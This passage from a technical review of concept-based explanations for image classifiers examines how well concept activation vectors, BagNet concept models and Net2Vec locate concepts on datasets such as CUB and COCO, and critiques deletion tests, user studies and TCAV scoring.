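Caltech-UCSD Birds (CUB) is better suited to testing individual concepts. It has about 11,800 photographs of 200 species. Each photograph has labels for concepts like "hooked beak" and a point marking each visible body part.

The benchmark in *Concept-Based Explainable Artificial Intelligence* uses these points to test post-hoc concept bottleneck models. Such a model uses a trained network, here a ResNet-18 trained on CUB, and scores each image with one CAV per concept. A new linear layer then predicts the species from these scores alone. Each CAV comes from a linear classifier trained on roughly 100 photographs with the concept and 100 without it. The classifier's only input is the average of each channel, so the CAV has one weight per channel, and applying these weights at each position gives a map of the concept.

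The researchers matched 89 of the 112 concepts to one of 12 body parts and left out those that describe the whole bird, such as its size. For each test photograph, they took the one, three or five highest-ranked concepts. They marked the brightest twelfth, quarter or half of each map, and counted the map as correct if the marked area contained the centre of the right body part. The ranges in the table cover ranking the concepts by concept score, by the concept's weight for the species, and by the product of the two.

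| Share of the picture marked | Maps that contained the part's centre | A random area of the same size |
|---|---|---|
| One twelfth | 10.8–14.9% | 8.3% |
| One quarter | 29.6–39.2% | 25% |
| One half | 50.8–59.0% | 50% |

The last column isn't in the paper but follows from the sizes of the areas. The maps do only slightly better than random placement, which is an easy standard to beat. Most photographers put the bird near the middle of the picture, so a fixed patch there might well have done better than a random one, and perhaps better than the maps.

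Concepts missing from the photographs can't explain most of the failures. A map of an absent concept has no correct location, and when the researchers ranked concepts by the product of score and weight, the top concept was present in only 49% of the test photographs. For example, the top concept for an American redstart with a black throat was "white throat". (A negative score multiplied by a negative weight is positive, so a concept can rank highly because its absence favours the species.) But when they ranked concepts by score alone, the top concept was present 84% of the time, and its map still contained the right point in only 14.9% of cases at the strictest setting.

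### Why a map for "grey leg" can cover the whole bird

The benchmark's examples include the nuthatch whose whole body lit up in the map for "grey leg". In another, the map for "blue crown" marks the area around the legs. The metric is inconsistent when a map covers the whole bird. The brightest twelfth of such a map may be anywhere on the body and will probably miss the leg, but the brightest half may include the whole bird and count as correct.

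The training labels are one likely cause. They record that a photograph shows a bird with grey legs, but not where the legs are. If species with grey legs also tend to have blue-grey backs, the classifier can use either feature. It will usually rely on the back, because the back is larger.

Suppose the last layer has 7 × 7 = 49 cells, as it does in a ResNet-18 for a photograph of 224 × 224 pixels. In the nuthatch photographs, one channel is 1 in the single cell containing the legs, and another is 1 in the ten cells containing the back. Both channels are 0 everywhere in the negative photographs. The leg channel averages 1/49 = 0.02 over the grid, and the back channel averages 10/49 = 0.20. The difference of means therefore gives the back ten times the weight of the legs, and a linear classifier that maximises the gap between these two groups finds the same direction. If we scale the larger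 weight to 1, the map is 0.1 at the legs and 1 across the back.

The analyst would need negative examples with the same back and different legs, so that the back channel cancels out, rather than more photographs of the same species. Birds with that combination may not exist, or there may be too few photographs of them.

The coarse grid adds to the problem because the cell with the legs is much wider than the legs and also contains some belly, branch or background. Even a perfect vector could only produce a bright block around the legs, and the brightest twelfth of the map covers about four blocks of that size.

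### A network trained on the concept labels

Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB*, removed most of the doubt about receptive fields by using BagNet-33, a network in which each position depends on a patch of only 33 × 33 pixels, with the patches 8 pixels apart. The network learns a vector for each concept while it trains on the concept labels, rather than using CAVs. The concept's score is the highest similarity between this vector and any patch, so the peak of the map is the exact patch that produced the score.

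One version learned from the labels that most researchers use, in which a majority vote decides whether a species has each concept. Every photograph of a species then has the same labels, even if a branch hides the legs. The other version learned from the original labels for each photograph. The two sets of labels agree in about 82% of cases.

The test measures the distance between the peak and the marked point of the body part, in pictures that the researchers had cropped around the bird and resized to 224 × 224 pixels. For both versions, about 95% of the peaks fell within 112 pixels of the marked point, the loosest tolerance. That tolerance makes the test weak, because a circle of that radius in the middle of the picture covers 79% of it. Within 34 pixels, the share was 42% for species labels and 48% for photograph labels, and within 11 pixels it was 11% and 13%. The table breaks down the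 results at 34 pixels.

| Body part | Species labels | Photograph labels |
|---|---|---|
| Head and bill | 80% | 59% |
| Wing | 21% | 39% |
| Body | 18% | 46% |
| Tail | 1% | 8% |
| Leg | 3% | 4% |

A circle with a radius of 34 pixels covers about 7% of the picture, so a random peak would land close enough to a part about 7% of the time, or less often if the part is near an edge. The results for legs are worse than chance because the peaks tend to fall on something else. With species labels, this is usually the head, which is the most useful part for telling species apart. A patch of the head is then good evidence for every label of that species, including "grey legs".

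Saralajew and colleagues checked this by blurring the part of the bird that each concept names. In the version trained on species labels, concept scores (on a scale from −1 to 1) fell by an average of 0.755 for parts of the head but only 0.135 for other parts. The misplaced peaks therefore reflect what this network relies on, not a fault in how the map is drawn.

Labels for each photograph can differ within a species, which makes the head a less reliable clue. With these labels, the share of correct peaks on the body rose from 18% to 46%. Concept accuracy was lower, at 75% compared with 90% for species labels, each measured against its own kind of label. Choosing between the two versions by concept accuracy would therefore favor the one that locates concepts worse.

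Legs and tails remained difficult with either kind of label. Saralajew and colleagues suggest that this is because they are small, lie at the edge of the bird, and are affected by the grid's limited resolution. The grid seems the weakest of these reasons, since its 8-pixel steps are small compared with the 34-pixel tolerance. A finer grid alone wouldn't necessarily fix the map for "grey leg", because the labels would still allow the network to use other parts of the bird.

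These percentages also leave out many hard cases, because they count only concepts that were present, correctly predicted by the network, and on visible parts. The CAV benchmark had no such conditions. The measures differ too: one tests the distance from a single peak, and the other tests whether a large bright area contains a point. The gap between 42% and 13% therefore isn't evidence that training on concept labels locates concepts better than CAVs do.

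### Learning the vector from outlines

Labels for whole photographs don't show where a concept appears. Fong and Vedaldi's Net2Vec (2018), developed at about the same time as Kim and colleagues' TCAV, addresses this by training on people's outlines of the concept. An earlier method, network dissection, looked for single channels whose areas of high activation matched such outlines. Net2Vec instead learns a weight for every channel, so that the weighted sum is high inside the outline and low outside it.

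According to Schwalbe's review *Concept Embedding Analysis* (2022), the main difference between TCAV and Net2Vec is that TCAV classifies the activations of a whole layer at once, using labels for whole images, while Net2Vec classifies each position of the feature maps separately. Schwalbe considers it hard to locate a concept with a vector learned only from image labels, even with attribution methods.

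In the nuthatch example, an outline of the legs makes the cell with the legs a positive example and the other 48 cells of the same photograph negative examples. The back channel is active in ten of those 48 cells, so its average among the negatives is 0.21. The difference of means is now 1 for the leg channel and −0.21 for the back channel, so the new map is 1 at the legs and −0.21 on the back. The earlier vector, computed from the same photographs without the outlines, marked the back.

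Outlines can't distinguish concepts that describe the same part, such as "grey leg" and "thin leg". If grey legs are always thin in the examples, the vector may stand for either. The receptive field of the cell containing the legs includes more than the legs, so agreement with the mask doesn't prove that the network detected the concept from the legs themselves.

Outlines also take a lot of work, since someone has to draw them for every concept. ConEx avoids this by generating the outlines with GroundedSAM, but Elisha and colleagues didn't compare how well vectors from outlined regions and vectors from whole photographs located the concepts. The best evidence on CUB concerns labels for species and labels for photographs, neither of which includes a location. A direct test would learn both kinds of CAV from the same network and photographs, then score their maps against outlines that weren't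 used to learn either one.

### One vector for each photograph

Net2Vec learns one vector from all the photographs of a concept. Mikriukov, Schwalbe and Bade (2023), in *Local Concept Embeddings for Analysis of Concept Distributions*, learned a separate vector from each photograph to see how much the vectors vary. They tested six networks, including convolutional networks and transformers, using outlines of people, vehicles, animals and household objects from two standard collections, COCO and PASCAL VOC.

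For one photograph, the method computes the same weighted sum of channels as a position-by-position concept map. It enlarges the result to 100 × 100 pixels and converts each value into a number between 0 and 1 with the sigmoid function. Write $s_i$ for the converted value at pixel $i$, $m_i$ for the outline's mask (1 inside, 0 outside) and $n$ for the number of pixels. The method then searches for the channel weights that make this agreement as high as possible:

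$$A = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i \Big(\alpha\, s_i m_i + (1-\alpha)(1-s_i)(1-m_i)\Big)$$

Here $\alpha$ is the share of the picture outside the mask. If the object covers 4% of the picture, $\alpha$ is 0.96, and a pixel inside the mask counts 24 times as much as one outside. This weighting, like the balanced error, keeps a blank map from scoring well on small objects. Net2Vec uses the same measure but sums it over all the photographs.

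Mikriukov and colleagues tested six networks on 950 COCO photographs. For five of them, the average IoU was between 0.55 and 0.77, depending on the layer. The sixth, a transformer called SWIN, ranged from 0.02 in its earliest layer to 0.65. Each vector was measured on the photograph it had learned from, so these scores are more useful as a rough upper limit than as predictions for new photographs. If a vector learned from a photograph's own outline reaches only 0.65, a vector learned from other photographs is unlikely to do much better at that layer. An IoU well below 1 on a photograph may therefore be due to the layer as much as to the CAV.

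Small objects were a particular problem because some of their outlines disappeared completely when Mikriukov and colleagues shrank the masks to 50 × 50 pixels, which made the IoU zero. In the last layer of a vision transformer, the share of photographs with an IoU of zero was 15.6% at this size, 10.2% at 100 × 100 and 4.2% at 200 × 200. The masks outlined whole people, animals and vehicles, so a smaller part such as a beak or a leg would disappear sooner.

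### What the spread of the vectors shows

The vectors for one concept often fell into several groups. In the two object detectors, the vectors for "car" formed groups for near, middle-distance and distant cars. In the four image classifiers, the researchers found only the near and middle-distance groups, perhaps because most of the classifiers' training pictures show one large object. The vectors for "person" grouped partly by activity, such as tennis or surfing.

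Vectors for different concepts also overlapped, especially those for "car", "truck" and "bus". Mikriukov and colleagues arranged the vectors in a tree by similarity and cut it into groups. They kept a branch whole if more than 80% of its vectors belonged to one concept or if the branch was already small. They then calculated the share of all vectors that belonged to the most common concept in their group. Depending on the network and layer, this share ranged from 22% to 61% on COCO and from 25% to 72% on PASCAL VOC. Some of the overlap arose because annotators had labelled the same vehicle as both a car and a truck. "Truck" also covers vans, pickups and articulated lorries, which don't look much alike.

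A single vector for "car" is therefore a compromise between several kinds of car, and may work poorly for the rarer ones. Mikriukov and colleagues found that even 50 to 100 training photographs, about the number used for many CAVs, are enough to average out the smaller groups.

But the spread overstates how much the concept varies. A vector learned from one photograph of a cat on a sofa only has to separate that cat from that sofa, so it can give negative weights to channels that respond to the sofa. The same cat on a lawn would produce a different vector. Mikriukov and colleagues wanted their vectors to capture this context, and when they searched for the vectors most similar to that of a cat beside a computer screen, they mostly found other cats beside screens.

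The vectors also vary when nothing in the scene changes. When the researchers added visible noise to a photograph (with a standard deviation of 10% of the maximum brightness), the average correlation between the vectors before and after ranged from 0.47 to 0.85, depending on the network and layer. They regard the vectors as robust, but these correlations mean that some of the spread would remain even among photographs of the same car in the same street.

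To test how much is lost by using a single vector, Mikriukov and colleagues compared their outlines with those from several kinds of averaged vector. The average of all the vectors for a concept did worse than Net2Vec's single vector, but averages within each group did about as well as Net2Vec or slightly better. The comparison used the best-matching group for each photograph, which may favour the group averages if the match depended on the known outline.

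A single vector can therefore work nearly as well as several, at least on average, if it is trained on outlines from many photographs at once. The poor result for the overall average doesn't directly apply to difference-of-means CAVs, which average activations rather than vectors each fitted to a different background. A good average score can also hide failures on a small group. If a tenth of the cars are distant, a vector that misses all of them but outlines the others with an IoU of 0.7 still averages 0.63. Separate scores for near and distant cars would reveal the failure.

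## Tests of whether the scores predict the model's behaviour

A map can exactly match the outline a person drew around the concept without showing whether the prediction depended on that concept. One way to test this is to remove the concept and measure how much the output changes. Another is to show people the scores and see whether they get better at guessing what the network will predict.

### Removing a concept from the feature maps

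De Santis and colleagues tested Visual-TCAV's attributions by subtracting concepts from the feature maps. Write $F_{ij}$ for the activations in one cell and $p$ for the pooled CAV. The amount of the concept in that cell is

$$\alpha_{ij} = \frac{F_{ij}\cdot p}{\|p\|^2}$$

Random photographs also contain some of this direction. De Santis and colleagues therefore average $\alpha$ over all the cells of the negative examples, call the result $\beta$, and remove only the excess:

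$$D_{ij} = \max(0,\ \alpha_{ij} - \beta)\,p$$

Concept deletion subtracts $D$ gradually as $t$ goes from 0 to 1, and concept insertion puts it back:

$$F^{\text{del}}(t) = F - tD, \qquad F^{\text{ins}}(t) = F - (1-t)D$$

After each step of 0.1, they run the rest of the network and record the class logit $z$.

In the earlier example of a photograph with a 2 × 2 grid, the pooled CAV for "striped" was (2, −1) and the striped cell had activations (3, 0), so that cell has $\alpha$ = 6/5 = 1.2. If $\beta$ is 0.2, the excess is 1, so deletion subtracts (2, −1) and leaves (1, 1). No other cell has an excess. The "zebra" logit was the sum of the first channel plus half the sum of the second, so it falls from 6 to 4.5.

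Deleting "striped" raised the second channel from 0 to 1, because subtracting a negative weight adds activation. Visual-TCAV's attribution ignores negative weights, so its size need not match the effect of deletion. In this example, the attribution of "striped" was 0.52, but deleting the concept removed only a quarter of the logit.

De Santis and colleagues summarise each curve by the area under it:

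$$\text{AUC}_{\text{del}} = \int_0^1 z^{\text{del}}(t)\,dt, \qquad \text{AUC}_{\text{ins}} = \int_0^1 \big(z^{\text{ins}}(t) - z^{\text{ins}}(0)\big)\,dt$$

An important concept should have a small deletion area and a large insertion area. In the example, the deletion area is 5.25 and the insertion area is 0.75. The insertion curve is the deletion curve in reverse, so it adds no independent evidence, but subtracting its area from the deletion area gives the logit after complete removal, which is 4.5 here.

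The experiment covered 49 concept-class pairs with 200 images each, at the last layer that Visual-TCAV can use. The table lists the results for the concepts with the highest, second-highest and third-highest attribution. The right-hand column is calculated from the two published areas.

| Network | Area under the deletion curve | Logit after complete removal |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet50V2, ImageNet | 14.2, 18.4, 18.9 | 10.0, 17.9, 18.9 |
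| InceptionV3, ImageNet | 11.0, 12.1, 13.0 | 8.8, 11.0, 12.7 |
| VGG16, ImageNet | 9.7, 10.3, 10.8 | 8.2, 9.4, 10.3 |
| ResNet50V2, gender of celebrities | 5.9, 8.7 | 3.6, 8.8 |

If the curves are close to straight lines, the average logit in the first row started at about 18.5, removing the top concept cut it by nearly half, and removing the third changed it almost not at all. The rank correlation between attribution and deletion area, computed within each class and then averaged, was 1.00 for every network except InceptionV3, where it was 0.75.

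These correlations are weaker evidence than they appear, because no class had more than three ranked concepts. A random order of three would be perfect one time in six, and a random order of the gender classifier's two would be perfect half the time. The ranking also came from attributions averaged over many images, and the areas are averages too, so the experiment supports the average attributions better than the attribution for any one photograph. A more direct test would check whether, among the 200 zebra photographs, those with the highest attribution for "striped" also lost the most when De Santis and colleagues deleted that concept.

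A more basic limitation is that the same vector defines both the explanation and the removal. Suppose the rest of the network averages $n$ cells and multiplies the averages by the class weights $w$. As long as no activation falls below zero, complete deletion then lowers the logit by

$$\frac{p\cdot w}{n}\sum_{i,j}\max(0,\ \alpha_{ij}-\beta)$$

This is the amount of the concept multiplied by the class's sensitivity to it. Visual-TCAV's attribution also combines the concept's presence with the class weights of the channels in $p$, so some agreement is built in. If the vector for "striped" stands for "striped and red", the attribution and the deletion will both include the red. The experiment can show that the formula tracks the effect of a direction in the activations, but not that the direction is labelled correctly.

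### Hiding the concept's pixels

Removing a concept from the photograph itself depends less on the vector. In *Activation-Based Concept Extraction for Explainability in Image Classification*, Bianchi, Campi and colleagues find concepts automatically by grouping image patches that the network represents similarly, and explain predictions with Visual-TCAV. They took 5,000 ImageNet photographs from ten classes and blacked out the pixels where a concept's map exceeded its 95th percentile. They hid the concepts one after another in one version of the test, and each concept separately in the other.

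In both versions, hiding the concept with the highest attribution lowered the logit most. The separate version is more informative because the order in which the concepts are hidden can't affect it. Its comparison is also fair if each mask covers about 5% of the picture, since no concept can then lower the logit more just by covering a larger area. But, as with ConEx's occlusion weights, the drop reflects everything in the hidden region, not only the concept. Hiding a random 5% of the picture would show how much of the drop comes from hiding a patch of that size, whatever it contains.

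Elisha and colleagues used a pixel test common for saliency maps. Deletion removes pixels from the image, starting with those brightest in the map, and tracks the class output, while insertion starts without the image's pixels and restores them in the same order. ConEx had the best insertion and deletion scores in all nine combinations of three image collections and three networks. Its lead over the runner-up, IIA, a relative of integrated gradients, was 0.5 to 1.3 points for insertion and 0.4 to 1.4 for deletion, on a scale of 0 to 100.

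This comparison excludes Visual-TCAV because Visual-TCAV draws one map per concept, and no single concept should account for a whole prediction. It instead includes a version of ConEx that makes its vectors the way Visual-TCAV does. The table gives results for a ResNet50 on a smaller sample of five images per ImageNet class.

| Map | Insertion (higher is better) | Deletion (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
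| ConEx | 59.2 | 8.3 |
| ConEx with Grad-CAM instead of LRP | 58.7 | 8.9 |
| ConEx with Visual-TCAV's vectors | 57.0 | 10.6 |
| IIA alone | 58.4 | 9.5 |
| Grad-CAM alone | 54.9 | 12.7 |

ConEx no longer outperforms IIA when it uses Visual-TCAV's vectors. This result supports learning vectors from outlined regions instead of whole images, but it does not test Visual-TCAV's own attributions, because this version of ConEx does not compute them.

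ConEx also has an advantage in these tests. It weights each concept by blacking out the concept's region and measuring the drop in the class probability, and the deletion test similarly blacks out regions and measures the drop in the output. No published ablation removes these occlusion weights, so how much the concepts themselves contribute is unknown. Occlusion alone doesn't guarantee a good score, though. RISE, a saliency method based entirely on masking the input, scored only 54.0 for insertion and 13.3 for deletion on ImageNet with the same network.

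More importantly, the test does not check whether the concepts are named correctly. Swapping the labels "yellow beak" and "black eye" would change neither the summed map nor its scores. ConEx could therefore pass while giving the user the wrong reason for the prediction.

Elisha and colleagues came closer to testing the concepts by hiding or revealing one concept at a time, in order of importance, on 1,000 images from 100 classes. With a ResNet50, ConEx scored 51.2 for insertion and 8.7 for deletion, compared with 48.2 and 9.6 for MCD, the best of three methods that discover concepts automatically. The comparison with ACE, another of the three, is less fair because ACE ranked concepts by their class-level TCAV scores instead of their importance in each image.

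### Taking parts off synthetic birds

In all these pixel tests, the output may change partly because a black patch is itself unusual. *FunnyBirds* (Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth, 2023) avoids this by using computer-generated birds whose parts can be removed cleanly. Each of 50 invented species has its own combination of beak, eyes, feet, wings and tail. The 50,000 training images include birds with missing parts, so removing a beak does not produce an unusual input. For these incomplete birds, the training target gives equal probability to every species that has all the remaining parts.

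For each test image, the benchmark removes one part at a time and records the change in the logit. It then correlates these changes with the importance that an explanation gives each part, usually the sum of the map's values over it. If $\rho_n$ is the rank correlation for image $n$, the correctness score over $N$ images is

$$\text{correctness} = \frac12 + \frac{1}{2N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\rho_n$$

An explanation unrelated to the logit changes scores 0.5. In Elisha and colleagues' comparison of six methods, ConEx scored highest at 0.64, and Ablation-CAM came second at 0.61. These scores correspond to average correlations of only 0.28 for ConEx and 0.22 for Ablation-CAM. Both maps order the parts better than chance, but an analyst who relied on either order for a single bird would often be wrong.

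The benchmark may cause some of the error. Hesse and colleagues point out that removing parts one at a time assumes that the network processes each part separately, which it may not. The 50 species are also a small sample of the 2,592 possible combinations of parts, so two or three parts may be enough to identify a bird. Removing one part can then understate its importance, as it can in ConEx's occlusion weights, and an explanation that marks the part as important loses points.

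ConEx also had the highest completeness score, 0.78. Completeness combines several checks of whether the explanation covers the parts that matter and leaves out the others. ConEx scored 0.92 on contrastivity, which tests explanations for two species that share different parts with the bird in the picture. Each explanation should favour the parts of its own species. ConEx's concept maps are the same for every class, so its contrastivity score must come from the class relevance and the occlusion weights.

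For this benchmark, Elisha and colleagues gave ConEx the five parts as ready-made concepts. The results therefore provide little evidence about the concepts that ConEx finds automatically, or about concepts such as colour that share a part with other concepts.

### Can people guess the model's output?

Schrouff and colleagues ran a user study on ICS, which adds up the model's sensitivity to a concept along a path from a baseline to the image. Of the 110 machine learning researchers and practitioners who had shown interest, 78 completed the study. For each of 40 pictures from the internet, participants answered whether they would label it "zebra" and whether an Inception network trained on ImageNet would.

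Everyone received basic information about the network: its 1,000 classes, examples of its training pictures, its overall accuracy (77.9%), the share of zebra photographs it recognised (92%), and three sample predictions. In one sample, the network had labelled a photograph of zebras with other animals as a hog. The first group (27 people) received only this information. The second (28 people) also saw class-level explanations for six concepts: "animal", "striped", "savannah", "four-legged", "horse shape" and "color". The third (23 people) saw these explanations and the ICS scores for each picture.

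The table gives the average accuracy at guessing the network's answer. Schrouff and colleagues called a picture difficult if fewer than 80% of participants agreed on its label. For the other pictures, they used the majority label to decide whether the network was right.

| Pictures | No explanation | Class-level | Class-level and single-image |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 40 | 0.69 | 0.65 | 0.82 |
| Network correct (19) | 0.66 | 0.66 | 0.84 |
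| Difficult (10) | 0.65 | 0.58 | 0.72 |
| Network wrong (11) | 0.68 | 0.68 | 0.74 |

Adding scores for each picture clearly helped overall. Class-level explanations alone did not, and may have hurt slightly (p = 0.03, without correction for multiple tests). Participants in the third group also agreed more with each other about what the network would do. Their average kappa, a measure of agreement that is 0 at chance level and 1 when perfect, was 0.60, compared with 0.35 and 0.28 in the other groups. (At least one accuracy figure must be slightly off, because the first group's overall 0.69 is higher than its result for every type of picture.)

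The gain on the network's errors was not statistically significant. With 11 pictures and this much variation between participants, the true gain could be anywhere from about zero to 13 percentage points. The study is therefore least informative about the network's mistakes, which an analyst is most likely to want explained.

The third group might also have done better for a simpler reason. ICS is calculated from the network's probability for "zebra", so the scores can reveal its prediction. If that probability stays near zero all the way from the baseline to the picture, so does its slope, and every concept gets a score near zero. This happened with a picture of a cross between a donkey and a zebra, where all the scores were zero and the network did not predict "zebra". The instructions also told participants that positive scores made "zebra" more likely and negative scores made it less likely.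 A participant could therefore do well by looking at the size and sign of the bars, without thinking about stripes or savannah.

A fourth group that saw the same bars without the concept names would have tested this. If it also reached 0.82, the names would have contributed nothing to the guesses. Some participants seem to have thought about the concepts. They questioned whether the list covered everything relevant, and whether scores near zero meant that the network would reject "zebra". Others said they weighted the picture's scores by the class-level ones, giving "animal" more influence than "color".

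### Can people recognise the concept?

Elisha and colleagues showed each of 58 participants a picture with one concept highlighted and five sets of example images for concepts of the same class. Participants had to find the set that matched the highlighted concept, and could choose up to three sets or none. The average selection accuracy was 72% for ConEx, 58% for ACE and 34% for MCD.

Participants also judged whether each concept was recognisable and described it in a word or two. They recognised 70% of ConEx's concepts, compared with 62% for MCD and 50% for ACE. For ConEx, their descriptions of the same concept were the most alike and their descriptions of different concepts were the least alike. The same participants separately rated ConEx's concept sets from ten classes between 7.9 and 8.5 out of 10 for clarity, meaningfulness and fit with the class, but they rated no other method for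 comparison.

Matching measures whether the highlighted region and the examples look like the same thing to a person. This matters because people can't use an explanation they don't understand. But the task does not involve the network's output, so a method that outlined beaks and wings without using the classifier could get a perfect score. ConEx gets its concepts from GPT-4o and GroundedSAM, so its examples are likely to look coherent whatever the classifier has learned.

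Bianchi and colleagues provide evidence that one set of concepts can be much easier for people to recognise than another, yet little or no better at predicting what the network will do. In their matching game, 216 people chose which of three groups of images showed the same concept as an example. Participants scored 95% with Bianchi and colleagues' concepts and 69% with those of CRAFT, a method that groups randomly cropped patches. In the pixel-hiding test, however, the two methods' curves were similar, apart from a larger drop for Bianchi and colleagues' top concept.

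### A language model as the judge

De Santis and colleagues used GPT-5 instead of people to test whether explanations show which concept mattered more. They took two of their networks that classify cucumbers, taxis and zebras, one trained without lettered tags and one trained with a tag on every photograph. The first should rely on the object and the second on the tag. They used three methods to explain both networks on 60 images of cucumbers and taxis, then asked GPT-5 whether the object or the tag mattered more. GPT-5 could also answer that it couldn't tell, which counted as wrong.

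GPT-5 chose correctly in 98% of cases with Visual-TCAV, 72% with Grad-CAM and 66% with integrated gradients. Grad-CAM's score was lower partly because GPT-5 declined to choose in 15% of cases. When GPT-5 did choose with Grad-CAM, it was right about 84% of the time.

The comparison gives Visual-TCAV a large advantage. For Visual-TCAV, GPT-5 received a separate explanation of each of the two concepts, with the concept's name, example images, a map and the concept's attribution to each class, so it could compare two numbers. For the other methods, it received a single heat map and had to work out from the bright areas whether the network had relied on the cucumber or the tag. A fairer comparison would leave out the attribution numbers, or give GPT-5 the sum of each saliency map inside the tag and inside the object.

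The result is better evidence about the attributions than about their presentation. If GPT-5 did pick the larger number, Visual-TCAV ranked the object and the tag correctly in about 118 of 120 single predictions. These were easy cases, because one network was trained only on photographs without tags and the other only on photographs with them. A network trained with tags on half the photographs would be a harder test, but the right answer could then differ between photographs.

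### What single cases can establish

These methods are meant for cases like the ox that a ResNet50V2 classified as a dalmatian. Visual-TCAV attributed more than half of the "dalmatian" logit to "spotted", and De Santis and colleagues suggest that the network may rely too heavily on spots as a shortcut. This is plausible, but a large attribution to the wrong class does not explain why the model chose that class. If the logits were 10 for "dalmatian" and 9 for "ox", and the spots contributed 5 to each, "dalmatian" would still win by 5 to 4 without them. The analyst has to compare the concept's contributions to both classes, then remove the spots from the picture and see whether the prediction changes.

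If the prediction does change, the network relied on spots in that photograph, which disproves any claim that it never relies on them. A single case can't show how often the network makes such mistakes, especially if the researchers chose the photograph because its explanation made sense.

Bianchi and colleagues describe a picture of a volcano that VGG16 classified as a traffic light. The concept with the highest attribution was traffic lights hanging from cables, and its map marked the electricity cables in the picture. The second was cars on a road, and its map marked the bottom of the picture. They suggest that the training set may contain too few volcanoes in cities. However, they explained the picture using only concepts from the "traffic light" class, so any evidence could only be labelled as one of those concepts. Erasing the cables would test whether they contributed to the classification.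 Testing the suggestion about the training set would require counting its volcano photographs or training a network with more urban ones.

In a classifier that labels celebrities as male or female, De Santis and colleagues found that "lipstick" and "beard" both contributed substantially, and warned that such concepts could bias predictions. The lipstick vector was computed using faces with lipstick as positive examples and faces without it as negative examples. If most of the people wearing lipstick are women, the vector may also represent long hair, other make-up or anything else that differs between the two groups. Deleting the vector from the activations would then lower the "female" logit even if the network ignored lipstick. Editing only the lips in the photograph would test whether lipstick itself affects the prediction.

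In *Coherent Concept-based Explanations in Medical Image and Its Application to Skin Lesion Diagnosis* (2023), a model that predicts concepts with a dedicated encoder instead of CAVs correctly classified a skin lesion as a nevus, or mole, but got one of the concepts wrong. The written explanation included the wrong concept because its estimated contribution to the diagnosis was positive. If the model did use that concept, the explanation describes the model accurately even though it misdescribes the lesion. A doctor who checked only the diagnosis would miss the error, and one who checked only the skin might blame the explanation for the model's mistake.

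## Agreement between single-prediction results and class-level scores

An explanation of one photograph can't show how often a classifier relies on a concept, so several groups combine the explanations of many photographs into a score for the class. These scores often disagree with the TCAV score for the same concept, sometimes because one of them is wrong, but often because they measure different things.

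### From single results to a class score

TCAV counts the images whose conceptual sensitivity is positive. According to Schrouff and colleagues, it uses only the signs, rather than averaging the sensitivities, because the scale of the sensitivities isn't known in advance. Their own class score is the average ICS. De Santis and colleagues average Visual-TCAV's concept attributions over 200 images.

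The table shows invented contributions of three concepts to the "zebra" logit in five photographs. For simplicity, each concept is equally strong in all five photographs, so its contribution equals its sensitivity.

| Concept | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | TCAV score | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stripes | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 2.5 | 3.0 | 1 | 2.0 |
| Grass | 0.1 | 0.15 | 0.2 | 0.25 | 0.3 | 1 | 0.2 |
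| Fence | 3 | 2 | −1 | −2 | −2 | 0.4 | 0 |

Stripes and grass both have a TCAV score of 1, although stripes contribute ten times as much on average. The fence's contributions average 0, as they would for a concept the network ignores, but the fence changes every logit by at least 1. The average absolute value of its contributions is 2.0, the same as for stripes.

Visual-TCAV would score the fence differently because it drops negative evidence. If all the fence's evidence within a photograph has the same sign, its average before rescaling is (3 + 2)/5 = 1, and the fence looks like moderate support for "zebra".

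Real results can also conflict within a class. In Eggen and colleagues' heatmaps, the spots of one dalmatian got a positive sign and those of another got a negative sign. A histogram of the single-prediction results would show such a conflict, and it would show when an average depends on one unusual photograph. For example, four contributions of 0.1 and one of 9.6 also average 2.0.

### Networks that ignore a concept by design

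To find out which class score is more accurate, Schrouff and colleagues used pairs of networks in which each concept matters to only one of the two. They trained one network to name the orientation of the red and green bars in the BARS pictures, and another to name their colour. They checked that the orientation network ignored colour by repainting the bars, which changed its predicted probability by only 0.001 on average.

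The other collection, BAM, consists of photographs of objects pasted onto photographs of scenes, such as a dog in a bowling alley. It combines ten kinds of object with ten kinds of scene so that neither predicts the other. One network learned to name the object (80% accuracy) and another learned to name the scene (91%).

The Model Contrast Score (MCS) compares a concept's class scores in the two networks:

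$$\text{MCS}_C = \text{score}_{C}(\text{network that needs } C) - \max_k\, \text{score}_{k}(\text{network that ignores } C)$$

The first term is the concept's score for its own class, such as "dog" for the class "dog". The second is its highest score for any class $k$ in the other network. Both use only images that the network classifies correctly. Ideally, TCAV should give 1 for the relevant concept and 0.5 for the irrelevant one, for an MCS of 0.5. The average ICS should be near zero for the irrelevant concept and as large as possible for the relevant one. The two sets of MCS values therefore have different scales, so it is more useful to compare how much each varies when the CAV changes.

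For colour in BARS, TCAV's median MCS was 0.93, 0 and 1 in the three layers. The TCAV scores of irrelevant concepts were typically 0 or 1 rather than near 0.5. With a black image as the baseline, the average ICS had medians of 0.41, 0.45 and 0.56. In the first and third layers, TCAV's MCS ranged from 0 to 1 depending on the CAV, while the ICS values stayed within about 0.1 of their medians. In the second layer, TCAV's MCS was consistently 0. The results for orientation are weaker evidence against TCAV, because a linear classifier could hardly detect orientation in the colour network. The orientation CAVs in that network were close to random directions, and a test of whether the layer encodes the concept should have excluded them.

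The table gives the BAM results at the last layer of a ResNet50, with 95% ranges over resampled CAVs. ICS uses the concept-forgetting baseline with λ = 100.

| Concept | MCS, TCAV score | MCS, average ICS |
|---|---|---|
| Backpack | 0.00 (0.00–1.00) | 0.75 (0.70–0.79) |
| Bird | 1.00 (0.00–1.00) | 0.73 (0.66–0.77) |
| Dog | 1.00 (0.00–1.00) | 0.75 (0.70–0.79) |
| Bamboo forest | 0.00 (0.00–0.89) | 0.92 (0.90–0.94) |
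| Bedroom | 0.00 (0.00–0.07) | 0.90 (0.87–0.92) |
| Bowling alley | 0.06 (0.00–1.00) | 0.83 (0.79–0.87) |

The medians of 1 for "bird" and "dog" are puzzling because they require a TCAV score near 0 for every scene, but at the last layer a step in any direction favours at least one class. Schrouff and colleagues may have taken the maximum over fewer than ten scenes. This doesn't affect the main finding that TCAV's result for most concepts depended on which CAV they happened to draw.

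### Why all the images vote the same way

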